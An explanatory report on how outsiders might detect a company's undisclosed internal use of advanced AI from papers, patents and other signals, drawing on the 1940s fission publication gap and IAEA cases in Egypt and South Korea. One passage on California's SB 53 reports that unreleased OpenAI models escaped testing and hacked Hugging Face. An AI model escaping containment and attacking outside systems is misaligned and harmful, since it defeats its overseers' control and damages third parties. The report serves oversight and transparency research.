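# Detecting undisclosed internal use of advanced AI from publication and patent signals

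## What outsiders can see of an organization's AI use

Organizations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also use them, including some that outsiders cannot buy. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organization that built or controls it, whether or not the public can use the same system. Undisclosed internal use is the narrower case in which the organization uses a system clearly stronger than the public ones and does not reveal that it exists, or does not reveal what work it does.

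Outsiders who suspect that an organization is using advanced AI without disclosing it could look for traces in its research papers, public code, patent filings, and the range of fields it works in. Scientometrics, the statistical study of research output, offers ways to spot output that is unusual compared with the organization's past work or that of its peers. No known study has tested this whole approach on AI companies. The evidence comes from cases in which people inferred, or tried to infer, hidden activity from published work, the oldest of which concerns nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

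### Why the strongest systems work inside first

Every AI model exists inside a company before customers can use it, so some lag between internal use and release is unavoidable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect this lag to grow. (In that paper, "internal deployment" means that only the developer can use the system.) AI researchers' labor is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A system that can do part of their job may be worth more as extra staff than as a product, and the gain compounds, since faster research produces a better system, which speeds up research again. Selling access would give competitors the same help. Secrecy also helps the leading company because rivals who don't know how far ahead it is have less reason to race.

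Stix and colleagues admit that the record they could assemble in April 2025 was thin. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and opened it to the public only in early 2024. An employee of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases do not prove that companies were hoarding models for advantage. Stix and colleagues attribute the Voice Engine delay to caution, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the months that models spend in house as a period of testing and refinement. The same commentary describes a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and gives only to its own engineers, which fits the economic argument better.

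The internal version can also be stronger than the public one without being a different model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Someone who tested the public product thoroughly would still learn little about these differences.

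### Use, existence and speed

An outsider might want to know whether a company uses AI in its work, whether it has a stronger model than the ones it sells, or whether that model is speeding up its research. These questions are easy to confuse, but much more is publicly known about some than others.

The leading developers' internal use of AI is publicly known. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

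The existence of stronger, unreleased models has also become public for two companies. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in a report on the risks of its systems. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but neither company disputes the claim in the replies Mills quotes. Some results from unreleased models are public too. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime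 numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

Outsiders have little way to tell how much AI is speeding up a company's research, and insiders aren't sure either. Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to help, caused by automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the 186-page August document, relays the company's view that AI is accelerating its research but has not yet doubled the pace. The size of Model 2's improvement depends on the measure used. On Anthropic's general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test that asks a model to find the root cause of problems from the company's own past work, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos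 5, the previous top model. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Axios quotes the company as writing that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

Even professional reviewers need the company's help to assess its internal AI use. The evaluation group METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report. Much of the relevant evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

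Outsiders don't know how much hidden models help the companies that talk about them, and they can't be sure whether organizations that say nothing have such models at all. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated plan is to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. Every system it builds before then would presumably stay internal.

### Could a company keep a research acceleration secret?

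A company may have both the motive and the means to hide its internal use of advanced AI. If its AI can do much of the work of building the next model, the company has less need for millions of customers and more reason to avoid attention. If its progress became known, rivals might double their spending, a government might halt the work or take it over, and foreign spies would know what to steal. The AI could also make secrecy easier. Large projects leak because many people know about them, but if a handful of researchers direct thousands of AI agents, few people have to know. The company can log everything the agents write, erase their memories afterwards, and use other AI systems to monitor staff computers for signs of a leak. It can also divide the remaining employees into teams that each know only part of the project.

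Staff leaks are another source of evidence, and the case for relying on them grew stronger in 2026, when more than two dozen people spoke to Mills. But leaks most easily reveal that a strong model exists and that colleagues are worried about it. An employee who says that research now goes twice as fast sounds much like the company's marketing, and would need logs or internal papers to persuade a skeptic.

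An employee who reveals undisclosed AI use has limited legal protection. The new whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A research engineer would probably be the first to notice an acceleration in research, but may well fall outside the new rules. California's older, general whistleblower law still applies to employees the new rules exclude.

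Data centers are hard to hide because they show up in satellite images and draw enormous amounts of power, but they reveal more about a company's computing capacity than about how it is used. The same machines can answer customers' questions or run internal research agents, and most of the construction would come before the acceleration began. In principle, an analyst could estimate how much computing the public products need and ask where the rest goes. That requires good figures for the number of users and the computing behind each answer, and a company could spoil the estimate by serving customers a small model that uses little computing. Data centers therefore seem to reveal little about an acceleration that lasts a few months, though they would reveal more about one that lasts years, since the company would have to keep building.

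The need to raise money also pushes companies to show what they have. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings in September 2026 and trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound, while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. But a company can earn its revenue from weaker models, sell narrow access to a few rich industries such as quantitative finance, or take government money. Investors have to believe in the revenue, which they can do without knowing how fast the research is going. The need for funding makes secrecy most difficult for a start-up with nothing to sell, and matters very little for a state laboratory or a division of a wealthy corporation.

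It therefore seems unlikely that a company as closely watched as OpenAI could keep a strong model completely secret for years. Partial secrecy, where the public knows the model exists but not how it is affecting the pace of research, is much easier, and the objections hardly apply to it.

### What companies must report

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require a report.

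A large developer must publish a general framework that covers, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of that risk. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal it has opened for these summaries. The public cannot read them because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but late changes removed that provision and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly bill analysis.

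The officials who read the summaries may not learn much about research speed either. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, through attacks and serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or through a model that escapes control. A company would have nothing to report merely because its research had tripled in speed. Kwon and Casper add that the framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a word the act doesn't define. They also note that officials receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot independently check them.

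A year after California passed SB 53, its AI safety law, the state is still working out how to apply it (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment). The law's first test came in 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the episode, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

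New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has nearly the same provisions on internal use, including the confidential quarterly summaries, and also requires developers to register, a process the state has already opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration gives officials a list of developers but not of the systems those developers run internally. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

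The European Union's AI Act applies to a system that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most general-purpose models that a company builds into its internal tools, though the boundaries are untested. Developers who sign the act's accompanying code of practice owe regulators a full report on a model's capabilities and test results when they place the model on the market. For a model used only internally, however, as of January 2026 regulators mainly received a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

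### What a signal has to show

Kwon and Casper hold that internal deployment generates no external signals, by which they mean the traces that products leave, such as user reports, independent tests and press coverage. A model that does research could leave other traces if the organization publishes some of the results, but these would be difficult to interpret.

A signal here is any observable feature of an organization's output that might indicate a hidden model, such as a sudden rise in the number of papers. Ground truth is independent knowledge of what happened, for example from an inspection or a later confession. Without it, nobody can tell whether a flag was correct. The false positive rate is the share of organizations without hidden AI that a method flags, and the base rate is the share of all screened organizations that have hidden AI. An investigator mostly wants the positive predictive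 value, which is the share of flagged organizations that have hidden AI. It can be low even when the false positive rate is low, if hidden models are rare enough. Evasion is a change in what an organization publishes, files or signs that removes the signal while the AI use continues.

How much a signal should move anyone's opinion follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

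$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{no hidden} \mid \text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{no hidden})} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no hidden})}$$

A signal multiplies the odds that a laboratory has a hidden model by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of laboratories with a hidden model would double their output of papers in a year. If only 5% of the others would do so, a doubling multiplies the odds by 12. If 50% of the others would, because they have all bought the same public AI models, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and even a real surge is nearly worthless as evidence. The signal weakens as better public models raise the false positive rate and as evasion lowers the true positive rate.

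A signal therefore has to be more likely under a hidden model than under the duller explanations, and there are several of those:

- Ordinary AI use, meaning models that anyone can buy or download. If this is the cause, similar organizations should show a similar rise at about the same time.
- Hiring, which includes mergers and new outside collaborators. Total output goes up, while output per author stays roughly where it was.
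- A change in publication policy. Managers may clear a backlog of finished papers, open a private code repository or start paying staff for patents, and in each case the work itself can be much older than its publication date. The same explanation covers a sudden silence.

These checks are rough, and the causes overlap. A company with a hidden model is probably hiring too, and its staff surely use public AI tools. To indicate a hidden model, the output has to be something that more staff, looser publication rules and the best public models could not have produced even in combination.

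## Missing papers as a clue: nuclear fission in the 1940s

Outsiders can look for missing papers as well as a surge of new ones. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and he was right. This is the best-known case of detecting hidden research from missing publications. How much it proves depends on what the Soviet government already knew, and on how often papers on a topic stop appearing for reasons other than secret research.

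### How the physicists stopped publishing

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough do, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before fission was discovered. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he tried again, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct the campaign that followed.

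Szilard needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was one of two then measuring whether fission releases neutrons. He wrote to Joliot in February that a cable might follow if the Americans decided on secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, and the French published their first result. By the start of April, Szilard's circle had won over leading British physicists, Niels Bohr, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. The cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

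Joliot refused. The French thought the key finding was already public, because a news service had wrongly reported that Americans had announced it. They also expected to lose credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact, and doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans. On April 22 *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. A week later, according to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German scientists met to found the "Uranium Club", which coordinated their fission research.

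Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing for most of another year, with a few exceptions. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design. Fermi, after objecting angrily, held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then, in June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

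Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the arrangement that lasted. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which circulated them by mail, released the harmless ones and held the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Weart dates Breit's first letters to editors to about June 1940. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April. According to Weart, no government official took part.

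The withheld papers were eventually published, so we have an unusually good record of what was withheld. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 articles and letters that the editor of the *Physical Review* sent for publication in March 1946. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium.

Withholding the papers also kept their findings secret. German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Missing papers can reveal that a project exists without revealing what it has found.

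### Flerov's letter and what the spies already knew

Flerov had a personal reason to watch the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. The *Physical Review* printed their report that year. It should have interested every nuclear laboratory in the United States, but no American replied.

By the end of 1941 Flerov was in the army and was trying, without success, to persuade senior colleagues to resume nuclear research. According to the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who reviewed David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995), Flerov found that no new papers on nuclear physics were appearing in American journals, inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

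Popular accounts credit Flerov's letter with more than the evidence supports. In Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flerov alerts Stalin, intelligence then confirms the Western project, and the army releases him in 1943. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) order the events differently in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the institute where Flerov worked. Soviet intelligence had a report from Britain's Maud Committee, which examined the military use of atomic energy, by October 1941, six months before the letter. Flerov was back at the institute in August 1942. It is still unclear what happened to the originals of his letters, though one reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science in the war government.

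Stalin probably first heard about the Western project from the secret police. Another review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that in early 1942 the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, drew Stalin's attention to American and British plans.

Earlier Soviet interest had come from published material. Plokhy recounts that a historian at Yale clipped a front-page *New York Times* article of May 1940 and mailed it to his father in the Soviet Union, which led to the first Soviet commission on uranium. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military work on atomic energy and pointed to research papers, most of them foreign.

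So the Soviet state learned little from the missing papers that it didn't already know. The Maud report explained that a bomb was feasible, which the absence of papers could not establish. Flerov also could not have learned from their absence how much uranium a bomb needed, which design the Americans favored or how much progress they had made.

The missing papers may still have helped. Beria feared that the documents from Britain were planted, and a gap running through a whole journal was unlikely to be faked. Stalin also had scientists consulted in 1942 without telling them about the intelligence, so they had only open evidence like Flerov's. I. N. Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, later called the lack of an American response one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb. But his recollection is third-hand, from a book quoted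 by JF Ptak Science Books, and no document in these accounts shows an official weighing the silence against the spies' reports.

There is also reason to be wary of how people tell the story. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit for the Soviet bomb. The story of a physicist deducing the American project from journals supports the scientists' side.

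### The Germans had the same journals

German physicists could have made the same inference. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) found no signs that they did.

The main evidence is the transcripts from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked that British and American journals had carried nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. He was off by about half a year, since the Berkeley paper and Flerov's both appeared in the *Physical Review* after that, but he had noticed the gap, at least in hindsight. When the news of Hiroshima came, most of those who spoke didn't believe it.

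Another clue is a list of questions that Germany sent in February 1945 to an agent whom the FBI secretly controlled. The questions were about heavy water, uranium metal and radiation protection. None were about uranium enrichment, and whoever wrote them evidently didn't know that the Americans were running huge reactors built with carbon. Wellerstein cautions that several of the Farm Hall scientists said little, and that intelligence officers may have known things the scientists didn't.

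According to Wellerstein, the Germans thought they were far ahead and saw no reason to check. They had also stopped publishing on fission themselves when the war began, so they may have assumed that foreign physicists were doing the same out of ordinary wartime caution. The American silence was stranger, because it began about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

### How to read a gap

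Flerov's reasoning combines three checks, which an analyst today could make more formal.

The simplest is to compare the number of papers with the expected number. If a laboratory publishes on a subject at an average rate of λ papers a month, and the papers appear independently of each other, the probability of seeing none for *t* months by luck alone is

$$P(\text{no papers}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

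A laboratory that averages one paper a month has about a 0.25% chance of a six-month gap. For one that averages two papers a year, the chance is 37%, so the gap means nothing. Real papers cluster around conferences and the ends of projects, so accidental gaps are more common than these figures imply. Even when the calculation rules out luck, it doesn't show whether the cause was secrecy or a change of interests.

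Following named authors helps distinguish secrecy from a change of research topic. If a laboratory's fission specialists start publishing on cosmic rays, they have probably moved on, but if they keep their jobs and publish nothing, they are more likely to be doing secret work. In the American case, whole groups of well-known researchers stopped appearing in journals, reportedly including chemists, metallurgists and mathematicians as well as physicists.

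The third check is to look for replies to a finding that should draw them. Flerov's discovery was an unplanned test, since American laboratories had both the equipment and the motive to repeat it. Most papers get no reply because nobody is interested, so this check requires an important finding and a reader who knows the field well enough to say who should have replied.

Fission met all three conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, everyone in the field knew who worked in them, and the subject had been producing a stream of results since early 1939. Breit's committee then cut off most of the American work within a few weeks, so the published record shows an abrupt drop. Withholding papers also went against the physicists' principles and meant giving up credit, so they needed a serious reason to do it. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, and Szilard suggested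 extra pay for young physicists who gave it up.

Even so, the method could easily have raised a false alarm. The Soviet Union suspended nearly all its nuclear research in 1941 because its physicists had moved to other war work. An American applying Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have seen papers in an active field largely stop and its leading authors disappear from print, and might have inferred a large bomb project that did not yet exist. Deaths, arrests, lost funding, paper shortages and failed lines of research can all cause the same gap in publication.

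Flerov is famous because he was right, but nobody has counted the people who wrongly inferred a secret project from other missing papers, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### Why silence means less at an AI company

AI companies may withhold research simply because competitors would read it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made publication harder and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a company began holding every strategic paper for exactly six months, it would publish none of them for half a year and then return to its old rate. To an outsider who didn't know about the embargo, the gap would look much like the one in the *Physical Review*, and it would set off an alarm based on paper counts even if the company had no hidden model.

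Total output can also stay high while particular subjects fade. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six universities using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found that the companies' safety work was concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems such as bias in deployed models declined. A change in priorities is enough to explain that decline. An analyst would have to examine each subject separately, and would find many declines with ordinary causes.

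An AI company gives up much less by keeping its work secret than Fermi did. The company owns the work, pays its researchers well whether or not they publish, and may prefer trade secrets to patents for commercial reasons. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of companies with a hidden model stop publishing on their best training methods, and 80% of companies without one do too, then silence multiplies the odds of a hidden model by only about 1.1. A lack of papers responding to a rival's idea is also weak evidence, because a company can build on the idea in a product without writing a paper.

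A halt in publication would be more informative in a subject with little commercial value, where a company had published steadily and its authors still worked there. Missing cryptography papers would reveal less, because OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that they had restricted access to their findings. *The New York Times* reported early that month that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the statement announced no pause. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

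This resembles Breit's arrangement more than commercial secrecy, since the reason for withholding the work is the harm it could do. But nobody had to infer anything from missing papers. If the two companies now publish little on cryptography, outsiders already know why, and the gap won't show whether a public model or a hidden one did the work.

The companies' restraint may not keep the findings secret for long either. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned in December 2026 against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Bohr similarly doubted in 1939 that important results could be kept from military experts.

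### Publishing minor work as cover

An organization can avoid a revealing gap in its publications by continuing to publish unimportant work. Breit's committee unintentionally did some of this when it released harmless papers.

In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris describes how American officials caught several German agents in 1944 and discussed what false message to send to Berlin. The security staff of General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to report that nobody in the United States was working on atomic energy. Groves thought a small effort would be more believable than none, so the message named people at certain universities who had nothing to do with the project. Wellerstein replies that a well-organized German reader should have asked where Fermi was. He adds that Groves generally trusted silence more than lies, because an enemy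 can investigate a specific lie.

An AI company could withhold its strongest results without lying, while still releasing real but minor papers such as new benchmarks, studies of old models and small improvements to known methods. Public AI models can help write these papers, so this cover takes little effort. If the company's best-known researchers sign some of them, the check on named authors fails too.

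Important work would still be missing, but that is much harder to count. Citations take years to build up, so for a timely warning an analyst would need specialists to judge whether a laboratory's papers had become less ambitious than its staff and computing power would suggest. Specialists will disagree, and a laboratory that has run out of good ideas would look the same as one withholding its best work.

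## Published papers that exposed undeclared nuclear work: Egypt, 2004

An organization's published papers can also reveal work it has not disclosed. In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, examined publications by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority and found signs of experiments that Egypt had never declared. The agency raised them with Egypt in September, sent inspectors, and in February 2005 reported a long list of failures to declare nuclear work. Much of the truth came out within months because the IAEA could investigate on site, whereas Flerov could only write to Stalin about what he suspected.

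### What the inspectors found

Egypt joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, which required it to tell the IAEA about certain civilian nuclear activities and let the agency monitor its facilities. Egypt had explored nuclear weapons in the 1960s without getting far, so the agency had a reason to take undeclared experiments there seriously.

Arms Control Today's *IAEA*, a news account of the agency's report, describes what Egypt had left out:

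- Egypt had imported 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and about 9 kilograms of thorium compounds. It had also imported or made 3 kilograms of uranium metal.
- Before 1982 its scientists converted uranium into other compounds and used imported fuel rods in experiments related to separating plutonium.
- Between 1990 and 2003 they ran 16 experiments in which they irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in research reactors. They had done similar experiments in the 1980s and earlier.
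- A foreign company contracted in the late 1970s to build a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Egypt tested it in 1987 but never completed it.
- Egypt was building a facility to extract radioisotopes from irradiated uranium, and should have told the agency about it in 1997.

Irradiating uranium produces plutonium, and uranium tetrafluoride is one step away from the gas that enrichment plants use. But Egypt had no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, and its scientists dissolved the irradiated material without extracting any plutonium. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the reporting failures "a matter of concern", but the agency found no indication of a weapons program. Egypt blamed the failures on "differing interpretations" of its obligations. It had either already stopped the activities or now placed them under monitoring.

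Some of the work was between 15 and 40 years old. That delay matters less for nuclear material, which stays dangerous for a very long time, than for AI. A company's hidden model might be ahead of the public ones for only a few months, so a paper that revealed it years later would be mainly of historical interest.

By the time the agency raised the publications with Egypt, it already had questions about the country. Its inspectors had found traces of nuclear material in Egyptian hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material, and had asked about them in 2001. Egypt answered in 2003 that the particles came from contaminated reactor water. The case therefore doesn't show that the agency would have singled Egypt out from its papers alone.

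The inspections left some questions open. *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, by Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspection department, follows the case through a later agency report and notes that Egypt found more unreported material in a nationwide search that began after October 2006. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas nuclear site, and the agency had not identified their source. Goldschmidt still saw no ground for concluding that Egypt had tried to evade its obligations. Egypt's atomic energy authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all the nuclear material in the country.

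This helps explain why the scientists published. Scientists who think they are doing ordinary research have good reason to publish it, and may not know or care what their government has declared. The case is good evidence that reading papers can uncover careless record-keeping, but much weaker evidence that it would uncover a program whose managers wanted to hide it.

### Why the agency could use the papers

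The IAEA had a declaration to compare the papers with. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* explains that the agency checks whether a country's declarations are consistent with everything else it knows, including the scientific literature. One paper about an experiment missing from the declaration is therefore enough to justify a question, and an analyst doesn't have to decide whether the country is publishing unusually much or unusually well.

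Outsiders have no such document for an AI company. Even California's confidential risk summaries would not list the research that an internal model had done. Companies' voluntary statements come closest. Anthropic has said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. If its staff then published an account of a year's work done in a month, a reader could reasonably ask how both could be true. This kind of comparison isn't possible for a company that has said nothing about its internal models.

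The agency's readers also knew what to look for. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the steps toward either involve recognizable materials and equipment. A chemist writing up an experiment on dissolving irradiated thorium can hardly avoid naming the material, because the activity that the country should have declared is the subject of the paper.

A hidden AI model is usually a tool, and its users can fully describe a result without mentioning what helped them get it. A mathematical proof is just as valid if the acknowledgments omit the model. An analyst could look for a few giveaways, such as the name of an unknown model or a computing budget too large for any public product, but the company could quickly delete most of them without weakening the paper. The quality of the work would remain as evidence, but no result is as specific to a hidden model as a plutonium solution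 is to reprocessing.

Expert readers are the easiest of the agency's advantages to reproduce, since thousands of people understand AI research well enough to read it critically. But the knowledge they would need goes out of date quickly. The chemistry of separating plutonium has changed little since the 1980s, whereas a reader of AI papers has to know what the best public models could do in the month the researchers did the work, which may be long before the paper came out.

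Finally, the IAEA had a right to inspect, and South Korea's case shows how much that right matters. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that the agency asked to visit a laser research center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004, South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, giving inspectors wider access and requiring the country to declare more. The agency got into the center in March, but South Korea did not let it take samples and still maintained that the laser enrichment program used no nuclear material. In August, when its first declaration under the protocol was due, South Korea admitted that scientists there had enriched uranium in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77%, close to the level that weapons designers prefer.

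In South Korea, an agency inquiry based on open sources also led the government to disclose, in October 2004, an enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981. The experiment used 700 grams of uranium oxide and barely changed the uranium's composition. As in Egypt, published information led to the discovery of a real but old and minor breach. The more serious laser work came to light because South Korea was legally required to declare it.

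Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable right to demand entry when a paper looks odd, and even METR's reviewers relied on Anthropic's cooperation. An inspector would also have a harder job, because the traces of a model's work are mostly logs and saved files, which the company controls and can erase. By contrast, samples that the IAEA took in Seoul in 1997 contained particles from a plutonium experiment done fifteen years earlier, even though South Korea had long since dismantled the equipment.

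### Screening the literature

The IAEA can't read every nuclear paper closely, so it needs ways to choose which ones to examine. El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, describe experiments by agency staff with link analysis software, which draws connections between records. The staff combined bibliographic databases with patents from the European Patent Office. They wanted to learn what technology a country has, what it might develop next and whom its scientists work with, and then compare the results with its declarations. Patents can give an earlier warning than papers because inventors often file before they publish anything else.

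Regine Schuler told Exchange Monitor that the software extracts authors, titles and institutions from technical publications, and that analysts use it to see which countries are involved, what material they are using and who is collaborating. She said the analysts discard what is irrelevant, and then people study the clusters that remain.

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes an IAEA system that continuously collects documents from the web for analysts to review and label. The analysts search for scientific papers by keyword, so they may miss a paper that describes a relevant process in unusual terms, whether or not its author meant to avoid notice. The IAEA has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel.

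Other researchers have tried to use the connections between scientists. An analysis of scientific networks by Miray Kas and colleagues (2012) belongs to a line of work that uses nuclear papers to identify influential institutions and estimate a country's expertise. This can show who is capable of secret work, but a country with a strong civilian program will have many such people. Lee, Song and Yang (2021), in *Nuclear fuel cycle–related R&D classification for implementing the IAEA's additional protocol*, classified papers by their authors, references and the words in their abstracts. Papers on the same subject tend to share authors and references, so a model can often predict the subject from the authors alone. The researchers report especially high recall for this approach, meaning that it missed few relevant papers.

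A program with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Papers about the fuel cycle are much easier to find than undeclared work, because nearly all of them describe legal, declared research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 papers appear in a year and 20 describe undeclared experiments. A program that catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would give analysts 19 useful papers and about 1,000 useless ones.

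The IAEA could tolerate that error rate because its analysts can read a thousand papers, reject most of them quickly and check the rest against declarations. A typical false alarm takes them little time. The same error rate would be a much bigger problem for someone monitoring AI companies, who has no declarations to check against and would be left with many suspicions that nobody can resolve.

The agency's error rate is unknown. The public accounts of Egypt and South Korea describe inquiries that found undeclared work, and don't include how many suspicious-looking papers had an innocent explanation.

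### Predicting a researcher's goal

Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious method in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*. They treat a scientist's papers as steps toward a research goal and try to infer that goal before the scientist reaches it. They tested the method on OPAL, a civilian research reactor in Australia, using 29,196 records from Scopus, a database of scientific publications. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method for Early Nuclear Proliferation* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2023) gives details of the test and its results.

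The destination was a 2008 paper on the reactor's cooling systems. Five of its nine authors had earlier publications in the database. A program sorted the words in those five authors' titles and abstracts into ten topics, based on which words tended to occur together. Each paper's weights on the ten topics then worked like coordinates on a map. The researchers divided the map into cells and added papers by the five authors' collaborators, which produced 603 occupied cells and the paths of 403 authors between them.

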